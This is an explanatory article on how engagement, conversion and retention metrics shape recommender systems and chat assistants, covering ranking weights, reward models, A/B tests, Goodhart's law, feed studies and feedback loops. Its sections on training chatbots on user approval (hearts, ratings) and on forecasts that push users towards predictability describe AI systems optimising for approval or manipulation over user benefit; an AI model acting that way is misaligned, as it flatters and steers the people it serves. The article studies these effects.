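# How business metrics such as engagement and conversion change AI systems, and how to detect it

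## What are business metrics, and where do they enter an AI system?

Business metrics measure whether people use a company's product and whether that use brings in money. In many products, software now decides what each person gets. Recommender systems, for example, pick and order posts, videos or goods for each user. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and social networks followed in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Chat assistants, which run on language models (programs that generate text), are a newer example. Companies use their metrics to build these systems, choose between versions of them and judge the teams in charge. A new metric, or more effort to raise an existing one, can therefore change what the system does, sometimes in ways that neither the users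 nor the company wanted.

### Engagement, conversion, retention and proxies

Engagement is recorded user activity that a company counts as use, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and sessions. Conversion is a user action with direct commercial value, such as a purchase, subscription or sign-up. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as a day or a week.

When someone opens a recipe app, the ten minutes she spends scrolling and the stew recipe she saves count as engagement. If she pays for the premium plan, that is a conversion, and if she opens the app again a week later, she adds to its seven-day retention. The app has no record of whether the stew turned out well. The company may care more about that than about the scrolling, but it can only count the scrolling, so it uses scrolling as a proxy metric, which is an easily measured quantity used in place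 of the outcome that is wanted.

Among business metrics, "retention" varies most in meaning, so two companies' retention figures may not be comparable. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a day-long workshop of platform staff and academics, uses the word for any measure of people's active choice to use a platform, including daily active users.

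Narayanan explains that companies use proxies such as engagement because goals like advertising revenue or contented users don't help much when software must choose one post for one person right now. Nobody can trace the effect of that single choice on next year's revenue. Engagement gives feedback on every post within seconds, and it produces plenty of data. Narayanan estimates in the Knight First Amendment Institute guide that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Engagement is also closely tied to revenue. According to another Institute publication, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

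Predicted engagement works as a proxy, up to a point. Several platforms told the workshop that they had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the normal feeds also contained many other ingredients.

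### Inside a recommender

When a user opens the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter), the software first gathers candidate posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traces the company's published code, describes a pool of about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't.

To search millions of strangers' posts quickly for good ones, two neural networks turn the user and each post into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the system keeps the posts whose vectors best match the user's. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls this "two-tower" design standard. The system usually measures the match with an inner product, which multiplies the vectors' corresponding entries and adds the results. If the first number stands for comedy and the second for drama, a user at (0.9, 0.1) gives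 a film at (0.8, 0.2) a score of 0.74 and a film at (0.1, 0.9) a score of 0.18. Real vectors have far more entries, and those entries have no names because training derives them from past behaviour.

After filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts, a second, more thorough model estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each remaining post. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions in the documentation of its feed code, including liking, replying, pausing over the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The estimates come from logged behaviour, roughly from how similar users reacted to similar posts.

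Fifteen probabilities do not make an order, so the system combines them in a ranking formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), taken over all the actions

Suppose only likes and comments count, and two posts compete for the top place.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with comments weighted 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
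| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

With equal weights A wins by 0.11 to 0.07. With comments weighted 15, B wins by 0.49 to 0.25. The posts, the user and the predictions are all the same as before. The order flips at a comment weight of 3, where both posts score 0.13. (The probabilities here are generous. On most platforms people engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them.)

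Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. They also point out that adding the weighted probabilities makes every reaction exchangeable for every other at a fixed rate. If a comment has a weight of 15 and a like has a weight of 1, a 15-percentage-point higher chance of a like makes up for a one-point lower chance of a comment. Weights can also be negative. X subtracts for predicted blocks, mutes and reports, which lowers the ranking of posts the user would probably dislike.

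The system then makes some adjustments, for instance so that one author's posts do not fill the screen, and shows the result. It logs what the user does, and engineers retrain the models on the new logs. This creates a feedback loop, because the system's output shapes the behaviour it is later trained on. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that the logs are a skewed record of taste, since people can react only to what the system showed them and pay more attention to items at the top. An online shop works in much the same way, with goods in place of posts and a purchase among the predicted actions.

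### Four entry points

A business metric can enter an AI system through training labels or reward signals, ranking weights, the A/B tests that decide which version ships, and the targets that managers set for teams. People who say that a platform "maximises engagement" could mean any of these. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar division, but they leave out training labels and split targets into company-wide figures, such as revenue, and team goals. The company checks the team goals over six to twelve months against a holdout group of users whom it deliberately keeps off the new features.

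#### Labels and reward signals

A training label is the answer a model learns to predict from past records. For a click predictor, the label is whether the user clicked. The choice of label limits what the system can take into account later, and people often choose the label for convenience. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches rather than thumbs-up ratings or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more watches. A click predictor pushes the system towards clicks only when someone gives its forecast a positive weight in the ranking formula.

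Language models lack that separation, because training on a score changes the model's behaviour directly. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. They then adjust how it responds by training it to raise a score, called the reward. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, normally with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. After enough rounds, the model writes the sort of answer that scores well, whatever the score measures.

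A business metric enters an AI system when the score comes from customers. OpenAI used user ratings in the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta, describes the procedure in detail. The team used as its signal the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's message, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. It trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then ran it beside two others that scored helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the team tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote four answers, and training used the best-scoring one.

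They picked the heart partly for its link to retention. Among new users, a heart ratio ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active between days 8 and 14. This correlation across users was adjusted for factors such as how many prompts each person wrote on the first day, but it does not show that a model with more hearts will bring more people back. Cheerful people may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

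#### Weights

Platforms have to choose the weights in the ranking formula, and they often want the ones that would maximise long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to find them. They say that experiments large and long enough to give an answer can test only a few combinations, while estimates from ordinary usage data mix up the effect of the weights with differences between users.

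Weights are also easy to change and hard for outsiders to see. When Twitter published its code in 2023, it left out the weights. It adjusts them often, so it stores them apart from the code and had to release them separately, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). Bekavac and Mayer found the same gap in the 2025 release, which runs to roughly 615,000 lines but omits the weights, thresholds and experiment settings. For many components, an auditor can therefore establish what the code does but not how large its effect is. This makes oversight harder, because a single edit to a settings file can reorder everyone's feed, as in the example of posts A and B, without retraining or a change to the code. Platforms including Facebook and X have made large edits of this kind.

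#### Tests and targets

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives one group of users the current version and another group a changed one, then compares the groups after a set time. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything except the version, so a gap too large for chance to explain must come from the change. Suppose each group has 100,000 people, and on the seventh day 40,000 people with the old version open the app, compared with 40,600 with the new one. Chance would produce a gap that size less than one time in a hundred, so the company concludes that the new version raises return visits and probably ships it. Tests that inform a launch typically run for one or two weeks.

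Return visits can shape a product even if no model is trained on them. Suppose a team writes forty small changes by hand over a year, such as a brighter badge, a new default setting and a reworded prompt, tests each one, and keeps the dozen that raised return visits. The product moves towards the metric much as it would have under training, only in coarser steps. A team can also use a metric to choose which models to release, even if it never trains them on that metric. Han and colleagues ran their heart predictor on ten successive versions of the chatbot that had not been directly optimised for hearts, and its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of hearts. They suggest using the predictor, alongside checks for safety and accuracy, to block the release of any model that would receive fewer hearts.

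The length of the test also affects the result. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a company that had run only the short test would have kept the extra notifications.

Targets act earlier, by influencing what people choose to build. Suppose a chat assistant's team has six months to raise weekly return visits. One engineer proposes that the assistant end each answer by suggesting what to ask next. Another proposes shorter answers that resolve the question in one reply. Even a well-meaning manager could schedule the first idea and postpone the second, which would then never reach an A/B test. The target would have shaped the product, but return visits would not appear in the training data or the reward model. Outsiders have little direct evidence of how strong this effect is, because companies rarely publish the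 planning documents that contain their targets. There is little doubt that managers use metrics this way, though, since the practitioners at the workshop listed daily active users and revenue among the ordinary goals of teams and companies.

### Goodhart's law

All four routes turn a proxy into a target, and the standard warning about this comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about auditing in British universities.

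Raising the weight on comments could cause this in a feed. Suppose that under equal weights people comment mainly on posts that interest them, so comments are a fair sign of interest. The platform then raises the comment weight to 15, and authors notice and start ending their posts with a provocation. Even if no author noticed, the ranking would now favor the few posts among its 1,700 candidates that are most likely to get a comment, including some that get comments because people quarrel under them. Either way, the new weight would weaken the link between comments and interest that justified it.

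Goodhart's law is an adage and doesn't predict how quickly a proxy will fail. A proxy can stay useful for a long time under mild optimization pressure, and only measurement can show how quickly a given one fails.

### Behavioural drift and data drift

Behavioural drift is a lasting change across updates in what a system does for the same kind of user or request, which nobody chose as a goal. For example, a platform might raise the comment weight to get more comments, and find that its feed also becomes angrier and stays that way. The increase in anger is drift, but the increase in comments is not, because the platform intended it.

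Engineers usually use "drift" to mean data drift, a change in the data that reaches a model compared with the data it was trained on. If x is a request and f(x) is what the system does with it, data drift is a change in the mix of x, even if f stays the same. Behavioural drift is a change in f(x) for the same x. A clothes shop sees data drift every autumn, when searches for coats rise and a model fitted to summer traffic becomes less accurate on them. It sees behavioural drift if a customer with an unchanged history searches for "rain jacket" in March and again a year later, and the first page now shows jackets that cost a third more. The shop has stocked the same jackets throughout, but it has released forty updates in between, each of which raised sales in a test.

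The usual monitoring would miss this. A data-drift monitor compares incoming searches with past ones, and the searches have not changed. A monitor of prediction accuracy might even show an improvement, because a model can get better at predicting purchases while the products on the page get more expensive. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly argue that fairness remains a problem even with perfect predictions, because ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility.

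In a recommender, the two kinds of drift also interact. De Pasquale and colleagues model a user's next state as a function of the current state and what the system has just recommended, so the system partly produces its own future inputs. If the shop keeps showing expensive jackets, bargain hunters may leave, and the customers who stay will click on them. Only then does the data monitor go off, and the alert makes the customers look like the source of the change. The routine response is to retrain on recent data, which would build the higher prices into the next model as if customers had wanted them.

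## Does engagement measure what users want?

A company that ranks by engagement treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and preferences that people report stated preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how the two can differ with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest may be hoping that the host moves the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have safely assumed that the guest wanted more.

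Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can see only their behaviour. Such a platform can still make its users worse off, so bad feeds can arise without greed, which people often blame because platforms earn money from attention.

### A user with two selves

The user in the model goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and has two selves. The deliberate self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Four quantities describe the situation:

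- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self wants another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. They call this moreishness, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

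At first the user wants to be there. This part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Then the deliberate self has had enough. Further items bring it nothing and still cost W each, but the user leaves only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, which gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

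expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items. The platform then tries increasingly moreish content that is otherwise the same.

| Moreishness (p) | Overrun, in items | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
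| 0.50 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | user stays away | 0 | 0 |

A team that tested these changes one after another would ship all of them except the last. Session length would double while the benefit fell from 5 to 0, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with zero benefit. As long as some benefit remains, the platform can make its content slightly more moreish and lengthen the session without making the user quit.

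Session length can also double because the content gets better. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the user again goes through ten items, but now the benefit is 10. The platform would log ten items in both cases.

Real content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v equals 2 + p. The benefit then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p rises to 0.55, and engagement is a good guide up to that point. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer but the benefit shrinks, until the user consumes 14.5 items for no benefit.

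Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best content available for only two reasons. It can be more moreish, or it can hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen even if the user never acts on impulse, for example with a long series of instructional videos when a single short one would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit.

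The model leaves out habit formation and assumes that users can accurately judge the downside of a visit beforehand. The second assumption understates the harm platforms can do, because a user who underestimates how far she will overrun will keep opening an app that leaves her worse off. The model also counts only the benefit to the deliberate self, which is a value judgment. Someone who thinks impulsive pleasure is worth something will find the results less alarming. The model doesn't show how often any of this happens, and finding out requires asking users.

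### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 sets of answers.

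The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it reflects whom people chose to follow. Earlier studies found that emotional and hostile posts get more engagement, but this could be because people follow emotional and hostile accounts.

The team preregistered its hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis, publishing them in advance so that it could not pick whichever results looked best. It also disclosed its departures from the plan. It ran out of money at about 1,700 pairs of feeds instead of the intended 2,000, and a survey error forced it to reduce a five-step hostility rating to yes or no. Neither change seems likely to have created the results.

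The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological feeds varied between participants. An effect of 0.47 is therefore about half the typical difference between two people's feeds.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
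| Authors' hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers want to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers want to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The changes look smaller in raw terms. The share of tweets expressing hostility to the other side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%, or about one extra tweet in thirty. Average anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a five-step scale where 0 means "not at all", so most tweets in either feed were not very angry.

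The last two rows come from a question about whether participants wanted to be shown tweets like the one in front of them. Milli and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Tweets in general averaged 0.53 in the engagement feed and 0.51 in the chronological one, while political tweets averaged 0.47 and 0.52. On average, people wanted the tweets the engagement feed showed them, including the political ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that this feed made people spend more time on the platform, but compared with the chronological feed, it barely raised stated satisfaction overall and slightly lowered it for political tweets.

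The team had expected readers of the engagement feed to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test for retention and contented users should be more likely to return. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The study has limitations. Its participants were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% against 43%). Rating twenty tweets one at a time is also not much like scrolling. And the algorithm influences even the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

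### Ranking by what people say they want

In an exploratory analysis that they had not preregistered, Milli and colleagues also built a hypothetical third feed for the audit. They took the tweets that each participant had already rated, ordered them by whether the participant wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides than the engagement feed.

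The drawback is that the reduction came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level. A conservative reader, for example, would have seen fewer attacks on conservatives and about as many on liberals. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed.

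This may be partly because the pool held at most about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the selection contained much less hostility and no more tweets from the reader's own side.

Even so, the result suggests that people may prefer their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. Milli and colleagues contrast this result with earlier work on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. A platform that ranked by survey answers would show people more content from their own political side.

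### Later studies on X and Bluesky

Several studies published in 2026 largely confirm that engagement ranking promotes hostile or unwanted content. The evidence that it harms readers is weaker.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label which of nineteen basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed, and compared these with the values each user said they held. Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal). For the values the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch doesn't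 affect everyone. Users may also hold a value without wanting to read about it, as when someone who cares about nature uses X to follow football.

The study also separates kinds of engagement, which is more useful for anyone who sets ranking weights. Posts that people liked or reposted correlated with their stated values, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on party and action. For posts they replied to, the average correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Yet the ranking weights published in 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people often reply in order to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts to argue with. They had only 961 recorded actions from 149 people, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. If the explanation is right, much of the problem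 comes from the weights, and a feed built mainly on likes and reposts would follow users' values more closely without any surveys.

*‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. A team led by William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Participants' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly, so a company that tracked only those actions would have concluded that the feeds were much the same.

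Brady's team also tried a feed that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. After the election, people using this feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This agrees with what Milli and colleagues found for political tweets. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' engagement feed only imitated those of the large platforms.

The main contrary evidence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing or affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people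 feel towards their own party and towards the other one). Experiments on Facebook and Instagram had also found no effect on polarisation. The readers in the Twitter audit felt worse about the other side immediately after reading a tweet, but this feeling appears either to fade or to be too small to detect weeks later.

The finding on wellbeing does not support the claim that the engagement feed makes people miserable. But people also used X more without reporting better lives, which one would not expect if engagement tracked benefit.

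Even the gain in engagement from algorithmic feeds is less reliable than platforms' practice implies. In the same experiment, people who gave up the algorithmic feed reduced their engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates the switch to a chronological feed and finds that it lowers retweets by 1.5 per user on average but raises them in about a third of months.

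### The case for engagement

Engagement still has advantages over asking people what they want. Behaviour is harder to fake, because watching a forty-minute documentary takes more commitment than ticking "more documentaries" in a survey. Surveys also attract careless answers. In the Twitter audit, about one in seven completed surveys failed a basic attention check, even though participants earned $10 for roughly half an hour's work. A platform that asks unpaid questions in the middle of a feed is unlikely to get more careful answers.

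This argument is about the viewer, however. Authors can still bait viewers into commenting, and even a sincere action can be a poor guide to what someone wants. The people who argued with posts on X replied sincerely, but that doesn't mean they wanted more posts like those.

A defender of engagement can also say that people misreport what they value. They may say they want serious news and then watch gossip. On this view, participants rated political tweets in the engagement feed lower out of embarrassment, and their behaviour is the more accurate record of what they want. The audit can't rule this out. But participants who were mainly trying to look good would probably not have asked for fewer tweets from political opponents while keeping the attacks on those opponents. They also rated tweets in general about equally in both feeds, so the embarrassment would have to be specific to politics.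 That is possible, but it would need separate evidence.

The strongest argument for engagement is that people stop using products they find useless. Cunningham and colleagues reported that users came back less often when platforms kept them on roughly chronological feeds, so ranked feeds evidently offer people something. Better content and higher engagement can also go together. In an experiment Facebook described in 2021, engineers demoted videos with borderline nudity for users who consistently saw many of them, and overall engagement rose by 2%.

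But the threat of losing users is a weak constraint. In the numerical example above, the user left only after the benefit had fallen from 5 to 0, and session length rose at every step until then. A product can keep its users by being slightly better than nothing, even if the company could easily have offered something much better. In practice people have different alternatives, so some will leave earlier than others. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest watching both the number of users and session length. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably becoming moreish. That is a reason to trust retention more than time spent, provided that people decide for themselves when to open the app. A notification or an embedded video can draw them in before they decide.

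### When the proxy holds and when it fails

Engagement is most reliable as a measure of what users want when they act deliberately, soon find out whether the time was well spent, and no one else is made worse off. Saving a recipe or reposting a friend's article meets these conditions fairly well, but watching the next video at three in the morning does not.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied that kind of habitual use. A large short-video platform wanted people to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. In a randomised experiment, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that it learned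 to supply more after the campaign revealed their interest.

Luo and colleagues describe this as a better match between content and preferences, and it may be. But in the two-selves model, the celebrity videos could have raised either the value of each item or its moreishness, and the usage logs would look the same either way. One way to tell which is to interrupt the feed with a suggested break. People who still want to be there will mostly carry on, so if many leave, they were probably staying on impulse.

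Averages can also hide what happens to vulnerable users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced personalised recommendations with average content from a platform's library. The share of toxic posts people viewed fell among those who had been seeing many and rose among those who had been seeing few, because personalisation had been concentrating these posts on the first group and shielding the second. A person with a gambling problem who watches betting videos to the end leaves the same viewing record as a contented fan, so a recommender will offer both of them more. Facebook's researchers showed in a model that even a slight initial preference can grow as the system keeps recommending content that matches it.

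An A/B test can also miss delayed harms, because lost sleep or a regretted purchase may not affect behaviour until long after the test has ended, if it ever does. Some effects never register as dissatisfaction. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to X's algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. They also began to follow conservative activists, and users tended to keep following such accounts after the algorithm was off. Readers will disagree about whether this is a harm, but it was a lasting effect on users that a measure of engagement could not have revealed.

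Engagement fails most completely when the harm falls on someone else. A hostile post usually targets someone other than its reader, who may enjoy it, truthfully say so in a survey and return the next day. Both revealed and stated preferences then count the post as a success. This is why the feed built from stated preferences still included attacks on the reader's opponents. Knowing more about what users want would not have removed these attacks, because the people attacked were not the ones rating the posts.

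## How does optimising a metric change a system over many updates?

Companies retrain recommenders on fresh logs and ship new features in between, so they repeatedly optimise a system for the same metric. A shift too small to matter in one update can grow large if each update builds on the last. The shift can build up in the logs, in the users, or in the company's choice of which changes to ship.

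### Learning from its own logs

Suppose a feed starts by giving half its slots to cooking posts and half to gardening posts. People click on 11% of the cooking posts and 10% of the gardening posts, and these rates never change. At each update, the platform divides the slots in proportion to the clicks each topic has received since the last update.

The first update gives cooking 52% of the slots, which seems a fair reward for being slightly more popular. By the second update, though, cooking gets more clicks both because people like it a little more and because the feed contains more of it, and the rule counts the two together. Each update therefore multiplies the ratio of cooking slots to gardening slots by 1.1. After n updates,

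cooking's share = 1.1ⁿ / (1.1ⁿ + 1)

This share reaches 72% after ten updates and 87% after twenty, although nobody's tastes have changed. The platform's overall click rate has risen only from 10.5% to 10.9%, while gardening has lost about three-quarters of its slots.

An engineer could fix this fault by dividing each topic's clicks by the number of times the feed showed it. Cooking would then stay at 52%. But the correction needs data on both topics, and a system that has nearly stopped showing one of them has little data on it. De Pasquale and colleagues call this problem exposure bias.

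Bad luck alone can start the loop. Suppose people like both topics equally and click on 10% of each. The platform tries out 100 posts on each topic, and gardening happens to get 6 clicks while cooking gets 10. (Gardening would get 6 or fewer clicks more than one time in ten.) If the platform then shows only cooking, it will never collect the clicks that would reveal the mistake. Underestimates like this tend to last longer than overestimates, because the platform keeps showing a topic that looks better than it is, and the new data bring the estimate back down.

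De Pasquale and colleagues describe a loop in which a model that is less accurate for some group of users gives them less relevant recommendations, so they engage less and the system's data represent them even more poorly. Feedback loops can also hide differences between users. In a toy example from *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender picks films for two people, learns from their ratings of those films, and wrongly predicts that they have the same taste. This error does not occur when the recommender picks films at random.

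Few people would want a completely random feed, but a platform can fill some slots at random, which engineers call exploration. In the cooking example, suppose the platform fills a fixed part of the feed this way, split evenly between the two topics, and divides the rest by clicks as before.

| Slots filled at random | Cooking's share after 10 updates | After 20 updates | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
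| None | 72% | 87% | 100% |
| 1% | 71% | 84% | 95% |
| 5% | 67% | 75% | 79% |
| 10% | 63% | 67% | 68% |

With 10% of the slots random, the loop levels off at about two-thirds cooking, and the overall click rate ends up at 10.7% instead of 11%. The loss is small because the two topics are almost equally popular. On a platform with millions of posts, most random picks would bore the user, so the company has a reason to keep the random part small. A random part of 1% barely slows the loop in this example, though it still provides some data on both topics.

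*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) studies the problem with a mathematical model and simulated users. What the system shows these users also changes their interests, so the feedback loop includes people as well as the logs. The loop degenerates when a person's interests keep moving further from where they began.

Jiang and colleagues found that a more accurate recommender was less safe. A system that knew its users' interests accurately and always served the top-ranked items degenerated faster than systems that were still exploring, because it immediately served the items users already responded to most strongly, and repeated exposure strengthened those responses. Adding a little noise to the ranking could speed this up, while more noise slowed it. They recommend exploring at a constant rate and continually adding new items to the pool, so that users'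 interests are less likely to settle on the same few things.

These results depend on how strongly exposure changes interest, which Jiang and colleagues had to assume. If people quickly tire of a topic they see too often, the loop could weaken itself.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A navigation app predicts that a side road will be the fastest way home from a concert, so thousands of drivers take it and it jams. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such cases, defining a prediction as performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to forecast. A recommender's predictions are performative because it shows people the things it predicts they will like, and people can come to like what they see.

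This overlaps with Goodhart's law but is broader, because it can happen without anyone gaming the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody on the side road was trying to game the app.

In ordinary machine learning, the goal is to find the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model the company deploys, and D(θ) denotes the data that result from deploying a model with settings θ. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *stable* if no other model has a smaller error on the data that result from deploying it. Retraining a stable model on those data gives back the same model.

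They illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a film service. Suppose the service offers comedies and documentaries in equal numbers. Left alone, people would watch 70% of the comedies and 30% of the documentaries it offers them. But the service displays a film more prominently when it expects people to watch it, so its forecast affects what they do:

chance of watching a comedy = 0.5 + μ + εθ

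Here μ is people's own lean towards comedies, θ is the forecast's lean, and ε is how strongly the forecast influences them. The forecast for a comedy is 0.5 + θ, and for documentaries all the leans have the opposite sign. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2.

The first model learns from people the service has not yet influenced, so it forecasts 70% for comedies. Once it is running, people watch 74%. The company retrains the model, the forecast rises to 74%, and people watch 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the viewing rate both settle at 75%, where θ equals μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25. The forecast is now exactly right, so an engineer who checked its accuracy would find nothing wrong. But people now watch five percentage points more of the comedies than they would have on their own, and correspondingly fewer of the documentaries.

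Perdomo and colleagues show that a model other than the stable one has the smallest error. Its θ equals μ/(1 − 2ε), which here is 0.33. It forecasts 83% for comedies when people watch 77%, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Its exaggerated forecasts are slightly less accurate, but they push people towards 100% for comedies and 0% for documentaries, and behaviour is easier to predict when it is more lopsided.

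Ordinary retraining doesn't reach this second model, because each round takes the latest data as given and fits them as well as possible. Retraining still changes what people watch, but it doesn't reward a model for changing people. A method that accounts for its own influence does, which creates an incentive to make users more predictable.

Retraining also doesn't always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with no flat parts) and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in people's behaviour. If any of these conditions fails, retraining can go on changing the model indefinitely. Even when retraining does reach a stable point, the resulting model may be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the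 best model, including one in which retraining moves towards the worst model available.

A company can check whether its model is stable by retraining it once and seeing whether anything changes. To know whether the model is the best one, the company would need to know how people would behave under every other model. So a team whose system has stopped changing may conclude that it has found what users want, when it has only found a model that fits the behaviour the model helped to produce.

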